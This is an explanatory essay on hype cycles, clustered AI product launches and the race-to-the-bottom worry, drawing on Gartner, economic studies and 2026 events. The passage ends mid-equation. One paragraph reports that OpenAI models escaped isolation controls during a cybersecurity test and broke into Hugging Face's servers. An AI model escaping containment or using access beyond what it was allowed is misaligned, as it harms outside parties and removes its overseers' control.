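# Hype cycles and clustered product launches in emerging technologies, and what they do to the pace of deployment

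## What are hype cycles and launch clusters, and why might they matter for safety?

Many people believe that new technologies follow a hype cycle, in which expectations rise to a peak, collapse, and then partly recover as the technology matures. The consultancy Gartner introduced the idea in 1995 and draws it as a curve with five stages. Gartner (2003) attributed the early rise mainly to speculation in the media, and the later one to better performance and wider use. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) explains that the vertical axis measures expectations and the horizontal axis relates them to proven value over time. Technologies often take three to five years to move through the cycle, and some never complete it. Gartner offers the curve to companies as advice on when to buy, and it can be useful for that even if many technologies do not follow it.

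Hype means expectations of a technology that exceed what anyone can demonstrate at the time. Those expectations may still prove right, just as a restaurant with a three-month waiting list before its first dinner may turn out to serve excellent food. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) lists five attributes of emerging technologies: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. Uncertainty allows hype because the technology's largest effects lie in the future, so nobody can check the boldest forecasts on the day of a breakthrough.

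A launch cluster is a set of rival products released closer together than would be expected if companies timed their launches independently. On 22 September 2026, for instance, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI released new artificial intelligence (AI) models within hours of each other, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. But when there are many launches, some will fall close together by chance. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reported a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models that ten Chinese companies launched that September, and put the American total at ten or more. With at least 26 launches in 30 days, some would almost certainly share a date even if every company chose its dates at random.

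### What a company gains by going first

First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that comes from releasing before rivals. For example, people tend to join the messaging app their friends already use, and leaving it means persuading those friends to leave too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a first mover can also patent or hide its methods, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before competitors want them. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

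Going first is not always an advantage. Latecomers benefit from the leader's research without paying for it, know more about what customers want, and face clearer regulation. Askell and colleagues cite findings that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. They describe their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate gain. Much of the worry about racing depends on assuming such a gain.

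Preemption means releasing something earlier than one otherwise would, so that a rival does not go first. A newspaper preempts when it prints a story on Tuesday, before one source has called back, because the editor suspects that a competitor will run it on Wednesday. To call this preemption, readers would have to know or estimate that the paper would otherwise have waited, but they see only the Tuesday edition. The same difficulty applies to every accusation that an AI company rushed a release.

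A safety externality is harm from an unsafe product that falls on people other than the company that released it. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with suspect brake parts. A driver who hears about the brakes can buy another make next time, but a pedestrian in front of the car was never a customer, so the company has less reason to prevent that injury unless courts or regulators make it pay. AI products can also harm bystanders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Much of the harm falls on the person in the picture, who may never have used the product.

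### Four dates behind one launch

Journalists write about the day a model "came out", but the phrase can cover four dates: when a company builds the system, when its staff first use it, when outsiders first get access, and when regular use becomes common. Release is the date outsiders first get access. Deployment means putting a system into actual use, inside or outside the company. Adoption is the spread of regular use among people and organisations after release. For example, a shop can install a contactless card reader years before most of its customers use it.

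The building date is the hardest to define. A developer gathers data, spends weeks or months on the main training run, then refines the model for particular uses and builds it into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these stages often overlap.

The dates for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview were well apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's abilities and safety tests, records that early signs of strong capabilities during training led the company to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review before wide use by staff. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic gave access to a small number of partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity and decided against general availability, so the model had a release date but the public could not adopt it.

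Harm can begin well before a launch, so counting only launches can miss it. Anthropic held its 24-hour review because it feared that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

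### The companies and their safety rules

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable when it comes out. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Facebook's owner, Meta. xAI now goes by the name SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. NDTV names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi among the Chinese laboratories. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's involvement.

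Pre-release testing is the safety testing that a company or outsiders do before a product's release. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. In others, known as red-teaming, testers attack the system as an enemy would. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A red team can miss problems, particularly if it has little time or limited access.

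In a staged release, a company first gives access to a few selected users, then widens it step by step. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess what the model could do. The public got access on 9 July 2026. A model released this way has two plausible launch dates, and the researcher's choice between them can determine whether it counts as part of a cluster.

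A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which risks it must test for and control before it uses or releases a model. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework. Most of the frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and if tests show that a model has reached one, the company must apply a matching level of protection. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight do so for development.

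OpenAI's Astra, announced in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). Not every cautious decision comes from a framework, though. Anthropic states that its own framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

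Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for it in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* said the product launches of early October "did not look like a pause". That is true, but a company can pace its most capable models and still release cheap ones every week. One of the October launches was Claude Haiku 5.5, whose selling point was a lower running cost.

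### The suspected chain from breakthrough to harm

The fear that launch races endanger the public predates the current burst of releases. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies often race to be first to market rather than to offer the safest product, and that those with rigorous safety procedures risk losing to faster rivals.

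Spelled out in full, the fear is a chain of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A breakthrough pushes expectations ahead of what the technology can do. The evidence would be forecasts and press coverage from the time, next to a measure of what the technology could do on the same date. The sample has to include breakthroughs that excited nobody, because a list of famous booms can only confirm the claim.

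2. Enthusiasm draws in money and new companies. Investors also respond to real progress, so money that arrives after good results fits either story. The informative cases are those in which expectations soared while performance stood still, or the reverse.

3. Money and new companies make launches bunch. Dates alone can reveal more bunching than chance would produce, but rivals that react to each other leave the same trace as rivals that all waited for the same new chip or trade fair. One would want to see a company move its date after learning of another's.

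4. Bunched launches reduce safety work. This calls for days of testing, staff numbers, a list of the tests that a company dropped or postponed, and above all the plan it held before its rival's announcement. Companies seldom publish that plan.

5. Less safety work causes harm. Someone has to show that the missing test would have caught the fault. A rise in accidents after a launch is not enough, since ten times as many users will have more accidents with a product that is no worse.

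If each claim in the chain independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in six. That figure is only an illustration, and the products could still be unsafe if one of the claims were false. For example, a company may skimp on tests because its investors are impatient, even if it has no rivals.

The claim about safety work has the most developed theory behind it, known as the "race to the bottom". If one company saves a month by cutting its tests, its expected place in the race improves and its competitors' places worsen, so they cut tests too. They all end up roughly where they started in the race, but with riskier products, and each would have preferred that nobody had cut tests.

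Evidence that real companies behave this way is harder to find. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one who expects market forces to push firms into releasing models that they privately believe will do great harm, and who cites the car and chemical industries as precedents. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental evidence rather than informed opinion. Pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. The volunteers had no legal department and no customers to lose, so the result is better evidence of a human temptation than of corporate practice.

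### The case for fast launches and rivalry

Competition can also reward safety. If buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, they will avoid the unsafe one or pay less for it, and its maker will lose reputation and risk lawsuits. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a source of danger but acknowledges that it does not always reduce safety.

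So the effect on safety depends a good deal on what buyers can see and who gets hurt. Few buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as few passengers can judge an aircraft's software, though public grades like the Future of Life Institute's may help a little. When the people harmed are bystanders, even well-informed buyers may not care enough.

The other argument for speed is that real use reveals faults that tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so extra weeks of testing on the same benchmarks would not have exposed the problem.

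I find this persuasive as a case for early contact with users, and much less so as a case for bunched launches.

A staged release gives a company much of the same contact with users while exposing far fewer people, and the company learns little from users if it ships the next model before reading complaints about the last. The argument also assumes that the company can undo its mistakes. OpenAI can patch or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any faults its first users find remain in every copy.

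## Do new technologies really go through hype cycles?

The suspected chain from breakthrough to harm starts with enthusiasm. If enthusiasm for new technologies rose and fell on a regular schedule, a regulator could use a chart to guess when money and rival companies were about to arrive. Gartner publishes such a chart every year, and most attempts to test the hype cycle have used Gartner's version.

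### How Gartner draws the curve

In 1992 Howard Fosdick wrote *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, an article advising companies on which computing products to buy. It included a graph in which publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology becomes useful. According to David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies and of the hype cycle, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted this graph and Fosdick's phrase "hype phase" for the hype cycle chart in a 1995 report. In an interview for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of a book on the business of hype, Fenn summed up the chart's original message as "adopter beware". Gartner later encouraged clients to use the chart for timing as well, for example by moving into a technology while others are losing interest.

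Gartner's 2003 guide describes the five stages. The technology trigger can be a breakthrough, a demonstration or just a press release, and usually nobody can buy a working product yet. Media coverage then lifts the technology to the peak of inflated expectations. The first products appear on the way up and are often expensive and awkward. A Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, though Gartner expected the chips inside eventually to cost about $5. Once the faults of these products become public, the technology slides into the trough of disillusionment, where reporters lose interest and many suppliers merge or fail. The remaining suppliers keep improving their products, and better versions win over more cautious buyers on the slope of enlightenment. The plateau of productivity begins when about 30 per cent of the intended users have adopted the technology.

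The odd shape comes from adding two simpler curves. One is a hump of expectations with little behind them. The other is an S-curve of maturity, meaning how well the technology works and how far it has spread, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If h(t) is the hump and m(t) the S-curve, the height of Gartner's curve at time t is roughly

V(t) = h(t) + m(t)

A trough appears only if the hump of hype falls faster than the S-curve of maturity climbs for a while. Suppose hype contributes 80 points in year two, 10 in year five and none by year ten, while maturity contributes 5, then 20, then 60. The total falls from 85 to 30 and then rises to 60, which is the familiar hype-cycle shape. If maturity instead contributes 70 points by year five, the total is 80 and barely dips. If maturity stays at 20, the total never recovers. The familiar shape therefore fits technologies that eventually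 succeed but mature slowly. These numbers are only an illustration, and Gartner does not publish an equation like this one.

Adding publicity to usefulness is strange, and the way Gartner places technologies on the curve makes it stranger. Its analysts agree on each position by consensus, based mainly on hype early on and mainly on maturity later. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from Gartner's clients among the inputs. Clients may well enquire about technologies because they have just seen them at the top of the chart, so the chart partly affects its own inputs.

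A technology can also be at two stages of the hype cycle at once. In 2003 Gartner thought speech recognition might be on the slope in call centres while still in the trough on desktop computers. That is sensible advice for someone buying software, but it means that "speech recognition" has no single path that a researcher could check.

### What happened when researchers checked

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tracked the 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaic solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. The comparison led them to "strongly criticize" Gartner's method and to urge the company to base its chart on a mathematical model so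 that others could reproduce the placements.

The study covered only three technologies over seven years, a short period for power stations, which can take that long to plan and build. Its article count also included hostile articles. The study is better evidence that Gartner's placements are hard to reproduce than that expectations never rise and collapse.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies in its reports. They kept the idea of hype but suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the older life-cycle models of technology. Since this paper covers the same 46 technologies and the same three test cases as the one from 2010, the two papers amount to one test.

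Another approach is to study a few booms closely. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones needed). They concluded that the patterns "vary a lot". They argue that how well a field copes with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. People can lose faith in one company's project while still believing in the field, or lose faith in the field while still believing that society needs what it promised. These broader hopes can help a field cope with disappointment. Three cases cannot show how common each pattern is, but they do show that there is more than one.

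The Economist's *Artificial Intelligence Is Losing Hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, despondency and wide adoption. Many others spread without these swings, and about six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, the four in ten that recover make up a fifth of the total, so about half must have entered the trough. On those numbers, the most common path has no trough, the next most common is a trough without recovery, and Gartner's full curve is the least common.

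Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) republished a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle charts that venture capitalist Michael Mullany wrote after finding no existing one. Of the technologies on the 1995 chart, object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer than expected. By Mullany's count, more than 200 technologies had appeared on the emerging-technology charts by 2016, about 50 of them for only one year.

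### Why the curve survives its failures

Mullany attributes the curve's popularity to two biases in memory. In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany writes that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" and argues that these biases hide this. Hindsight bias makes people remember their old predictions as better than they were. Survivorship bias makes technologies that recovered from their troughs, such as the internet, easier to recall than those that never did, because we use the successful ones every day.

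Gartner's list also has a selection problem, because its analysts pick technologies that already attract attention. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public discussion of factory automation, while programmable logic controllers, which switch machinery on and off in the right order, got little notice and arguably changed factories more. Gartner's list will tend to leave out technologies like these controllers, which are the cases needed to estimate how often breakthroughs happen without hype.

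The bias is most misleading when a technology is at the bottom of the trough. Gerard complains that promoters of blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind Bitcoin, point to the curve as proof that recovery is on its way. But being in the trough is only evidence that people are disappointed, as they also are with technologies that don't work. If The Economist's estimate is right, the chance of recovery from that point is about four in ten.

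The curve is also hard to refute because its vertical axis has no units. It doesn't define how far expectations must fall to count as a trough, and Gartner scales each technology's hype to that technology's importance. The horizontal axis is almost as vague. In 2003 Gartner allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and up to two decades for slow ones. In The Irish Times, Gartner's Mark Raskino put the range at 10 to 30 years. A technology that has disappointed people for 15 years may therefore have failed, or may be only halfway through the cycle.

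Gartner's 2003 guide also lists exceptions: "phoenix" technologies that go through the cycle repeatedly (artificial intelligence was one of its examples), "ghosts" that work but that few people want, and technologies that disappear into other products or become extinct. Each category describes something real, but together they let Gartner explain almost any technology's history without counting it as a failure of the model.

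Even an honest search for peaks can mislead, because any quantity that fluctuates has a highest point with lower values after it. A researcher who plots news articles about 50 technologies will therefore find a "peak" followed by a "decline" in nearly all of them, including any whose coverage varied at random. A fair test would need rules fixed in advance. For example, it could require coverage to fall by at least half within three years of its peak and then regain half of the loss within ten, and compare the share of technologies that pass with the share of random series that do. A test could start from the usable numbers in Gartner's guide, such as less than 5 per cent adoption at the start of the slope and 30 per cent at the plateau.

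Gartner did not recommend the chart for choosing between technologies. In 2003 it pointed clients to other methods that rate the opportunities against each other.

### Why enthusiasm overshoots

Booms do happen, whatever their average shape, and sociologists, economists and historians have offered several explanations of why expectations run too high.

One explanation comes from the sociology of expectations. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that "promises are converted into requirements". Suppose a research team says that a battery at half the usual price is possible within five years. A funder believes the claim and writes the price and date into the contract, so the team must now meet a target that began as a hopeful remark. Other companies hear about the contract, and their shareholders ask why they have no programme for cheap batteries, which puts pressure on companies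 that never made the promise. Van Lente also studied the promise of technology in Western culture as a whole, using the worldwide race for high-definition television as an illustration.

This matters for launch timing because promises to investors often come with dates. A company that has raised money for a product due in the spring has a reason to release it then, regardless of what its rivals do. Van Lente's evidence comes from case studies, though, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how often it is decisive.

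Not all such promises are deceitful. Some technologies need people to believe in them before there can be evidence. Companies won't build charging stations unless they expect someone to make electric cars, and few drivers want the cars until there are charging stations. A shared and somewhat inflated expectation can get both built. A promise should be judged by whether the people making it revise it when results come in.

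Prices can also be too high when investors are right on average. Suppose 20 investors each estimate what a start-up is worth. Their estimates range from $4 million to $20 million and average $10 million, the correct value. The start-up needs only one investor, so it sells its shares to the one with the highest estimate, at a price near $20 million. The less anyone knows about a technology, the more the estimates vary and the more the price overshoots. Pessimists can lower the price of publicly traded shares by betting against the company, but nobody can easily do that with a private start-up.

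Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, ask why some new technologies produce speculative bubbles and others do not. They study both kinds, which avoids learning only from famous booms. They emphasise four conditions: great uncertainty about how anyone will make money, "pure-play" companies whose fortunes depend on the one technology, a supply of inexperienced investors, and a story that persuades many people of the same future at once. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic, for example, gave American aviation its story.

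AI closely fits Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions. Nobody knows which companies will keep the profits, firms like Anthropic do little besides AI, anyone with a phone can buy shares, and the story is about machines that outdo the best human minds. These conditions make a bubble more likely, but investors can't use them to predict when it will end, and the story could still be true.

Carlota Perez, an economist of technological change, goes further, arguing in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that booms are a normal part of how major technologies arrive. She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting around half a century. In the first part, financiers pour money into the new industry, asset prices stop reflecting real earnings, and a crash follows. The crash ruins many investors but leaves the railways, cables or factories behind. Governments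 then write new rules, and in a longer second period the technology spreads through the whole economy.

Perez's account helps explain why people who lost their money paid for so much useful infrastructure. As a forecasting tool, it has the same weakness as Gartner's curve. It rests on only five cases, historians can argue about where each begins and ends, and Perez picked them because they turned out to be revolutions. It also depends on infrastructure lasting. Railway lines serve for generations, while AI chips fall behind newer ones in a few years, although a data centre's buildings and power connections last longer.

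*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared American start-ups that first received venture capital in "hot" periods, when investors were funding many new companies, with those that first received it in quieter times. The hot-market companies were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market had higher valuations on their first day and held more patents, which later patents cited more often. Careless investing alone would not explain why these companies did better than their counterparts from quiet periods. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful funding lets investors back more unusual ideas, because a start-up that does fairly well can count on finding the next round of funding.

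Good ideas might instead cause hot markets, in which case the companies would have been just as inventive in a quiet year. But the pattern remained in a test meant to rule this out, which used swings in the supply of investment money that had little to do with start-ups' ideas. Booms therefore seem to produce both more failures and more original companies. Patents and first-day valuations don't measure whether the products were safe.

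### Generative AI on the curve

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2020 (BigDATAwire, *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment*, 2024), two years before ChatGPT. Gartner put it at the peak in 2023. By August 2024, Gartner (2024) described it as "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", with companies turning from excitement about the models to uses that would earn back their cost. In a June 2024 report quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*, Gartner said that investment had reached a new high but that generative AI had mostly not yet delivered the value businesses expected. In 2025, Gartner moved generative AI into the trough and put AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, at the peak.

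Many people shared that view at the time. On 5 September 2024, two days after shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell steeply, Hiltzik wrote in the Los Angeles Times that companies which had rushed into AI were finding that "usefulness is elusive" (*The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, 2024). In August 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called NANDA reported, in *The GenAI Divide*, that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The figure became much better known than the evidence behind it, which consisted of 52 interviews, a survey of 153 managers and a review of publicly announced projects. Still, many businesses were disappointed with their first attempts at using AI.

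Forecasts of what AI would be able to do, by contrast, were mostly too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI, scored 18 months of them in *AI Wasn't Overhyped. Almost Everyone Underestimated It* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were also too low, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too high.

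Two of Todd's examples show how far forecasts fell short. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (the latest sales scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that AI models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had scored 94 per cent by September. Todd was more bullish than most and his forecast was still far too low, so a panel full of sceptics cannot explain the underestimates.

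Revenue is the more informative of the two measures because customers have to pay, whereas a model can score very well on a benchmark and be of little use in an office. But some of that revenue comes from start-ups that depend on investors' enthusiasm, and it would disappear if the enthusiasm did. Eighteen months in one field is also a single episode, in which most of the forecasters were wrong in the same direction for the same reasons. It is good evidence that people underrated AI in 2025, but weak evidence that they underrate new technologies in general.

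Hiltzik's claim about usefulness looks wrong given the revenue, but the column's complaint that developers had failed to stop chatbots inventing answers has held up better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI Has the #2 Model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent the month before, so the problem can be at least partly fixed.

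The pattern only partly matched a hype cycle. Expectations in 2023 ran ahead of what anyone could demonstrate, and many buyers were let down. But the technology kept improving during the supposed trough, and funding continued, which Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* gives as one reason AI was moving through the stages so fast. In terms of the equation above, the maturity curve rose early enough to offset most of the dip.

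Generative AI also fits badly with the rule in Gartner's 2003 guide that the peak comes when almost nobody has adopted a technology, since ChatGPT alone had 100 million weekly users in 2023. Its closest match in the guide is the exception for instant messaging and text messages, whose use took off before or during the peak of attention. Buyers who treated the trough as a reason to wait would have missed out for two years. They would also have misread the chart, since Gartner wrote in the guide that disappointment is no reason in itself to ignore a technology.

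### Overvalued shares and overrated technology

In the autumn of 2026 the doubts moved to the stock market. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent and ended the day about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI Stocks Suffer Their Biggest Sell-Off in Months*, 2026). Chip companies did worse, and the PHLX index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). After another drop on 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, less than 1 per cent below its level after the November fall (Xinhua, *U.S. Stocks Sink as AI Sell-Off Deepens*, 2026).

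In between, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Pulled Off the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026) describes an offering on 19 November of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A record share sale two weeks after a crash suggests that investors still believed in the technology, though their view of the company's value changed quickly. Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a Boom or a Bust?* (2026) reported that the price fell below $83 within a week and was about 45 per cent above it by 4 December.

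By those figures, the market's estimate of Anthropic's worth rose by more than $600 billion in about two weeks. Anthropic published striking results in mathematics and cryptography during that time, but they seem unlikely to account for such a large increase. Much of it must have come from investors changing their minds about one another, interest rates, or how much of AI's benefit one company can keep.

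A share price is a guess about a company's future profits, and it can be badly wrong even when investors are right about the technology. If five AI companies are competing in a market that will be worth $1 trillion to the winner and nothing to the rest, all five together are worth $1 trillion. But if the shareholders of each company think it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, they will pay $400 billion for each, or $2 trillion in total. Even if AI then does exactly what everyone expected, investors as a group will lose half their money. Competition can also cause losses when investors judge the odds correctly, because rivals who undercut each other pass the gains on to customers. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value after the dot-com boom, while the number of people using the internet kept growing.

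The reported reasons for the November sell-off are consistent with this. Reuters's *Gathering AI Storm Clouds Doom Tech Stocks to Darkest Day in a Year* (2026) listed worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these worries was that the models had turned out to be less capable than investors had thought. Evidence that the technology is overrated would be tests in which models stopped improving, or customers choosing not to renew after a year of using AI.

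The two kinds of error are partly connected. AI companies pay for chips and data centres partly with investors' money, so a long slump in share prices could slow the technology down even if nothing were wrong with it. High share prices can also keep a weak technology going for years by funding another attempt. The sell-off could therefore still turn into a kind of trough caused by finance, but a month of falling and recovering prices is too short a period to tell.

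Buyers of technology, like buyers of shares, can foresee a trend correctly and still buy the wrong thing. Fosdick's 1992 article describes a large manufacturer that correctly predicted, in the early 1980s, that computing would move from central machines to many smaller ones spread around a company, so it invested heavily in the IBM 8100, a small computer. By the end of the decade it was paying to replace the hardware and software and retrain its staff, because distributed computing ran on Unix instead.

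## Why do rival companies launch at the same time?

Enthusiasm can fill an industry with money and new companies, but it does not explain why two of them would release products on the same day. There are at least six possible reasons. Some involve no rivalry, and in one a company gets extra time to finish its product, so clustered launches alone do not show that any company hurried.

### Six possible causes

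The simplest reason is that rivals get access to the same new technology at the same time. When a chipmaker ships a faster phone processor in the autumn, many phone makers can release faster phones that winter, and would do so even if they had never heard of each other. Inventions cluster in this way too. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a similar device. Both men had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire. But the two sides may also have been racing to the patent office, and historians still argue about whether Bell's side knew what Gray was doing.

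Shared calendars can also lead rivals to launch at the same time. Toy companies launch before Christmas, and electronics companies save announcements for trade fairs and conferences, where reporters and buyers are already gathered.

In the remaining causes, a company reacts to a rival. It may launch early to preempt a competitor, or hold back a finished product and release it on the day the competitor announces its own. Holding back can work because buyers hesitate when they expect something better. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of economists' models, describes one in which news of a coming discovery leads firms to put off adopting technology they can already buy. A company with a finished product can therefore delay its rival's customers just as they are about to buy.

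A company may also be waiting to learn whether anyone wants the product. In another model in Hoppe's survey, the first company to adopt a technology shows the rest how good the technology is, so each would rather another went first, and there is some chance that nobody ever does. Long delays do occur. The basic oxygen furnace, a big advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it made up 80 per cent of American steel capacity. Producers may have waited to learn from the early adopters, or for the furnace itself to improve.

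Competition for attention is the hardest cause to assess because it can move launch dates closer together or further apart. A company may announce at about the same time as a rival so that articles about the rival mention it too. But film studios often move a film away from a blockbuster's opening weekend.

| Cause | Effect on a company's release date | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
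| Shared ingredients | Sets the earliest possible date for everyone | Products resemble each other; companies with earlier access release earlier; university laboratories get there at about the same time |
| Shared calendar | Earlier or later, to meet the event | Bunches recur every year, include companies that do not compete, and move when the event moves |
| Preemption | Earlier | A company brings its date forward after hearing of a rival's plans, and the product is less finished |
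| Holding back | Later | The product was ready for weeks, and the reply comes within hours |
| Learning from a rival | Later, until the rival succeeds | The gap is at least as long as it takes to build the product, and no burst follows a flop |
| Competing for attention | A few days either way | The date changes but the product does not |

These causes can combine. Complex products take longer than a few hours to build, so learning alone cannot explain a reply within hours of a surprise launch. The company must already have had the product, perhaps because it got the same ingredients as its rival, and then chosen the day to launch it.

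The causes are hard to tell apart in practice. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) cites studies of computer-controlled machine tools, cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery shops. In each study, a company became more likely to adopt the technology once a rival had, which the researchers attributed to information or experience spreading between companies. The paper points out that preemption alone could produce the same acceleration. Much of this evidence is also recorded by year, so a company that adopts in December looks the same as one that adopted in January of the same year.

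An older debate is about whether innovations bunch together over decades. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s that innovations arrive in swarms because pioneers remove obstacles for the imitators who follow. Later writers compiled lists of major innovations and claimed that the swarms drive long waves of growth and depression. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested this claim in *Breaking the Waves* (2003). They started from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a year if each arrives independently. With an average of two innovations a year, roughly one year in seven would have none and another one in seven would have four or more, so a list can look lumpy even when its entries are unconnected. They found somewhat more variation than this but no support for stronger forms of clustering, and concluded that the long-wave writers had claimed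 more than the evidence supported. Their lists cover major inventions over many decades, so the result does not settle whether phone makers copy each other's launch dates, but the same kind of test works for launches in a single month.

### How a race brings the first launch forward

Preemption is the cause that worries people who fear unsafe products. The classic analysis is *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), a game in which two companies decide when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper with time. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) adapts it into a game about when to release a product that gets better with time.

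In Qi's example the quality of the product after t years of development is

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt)

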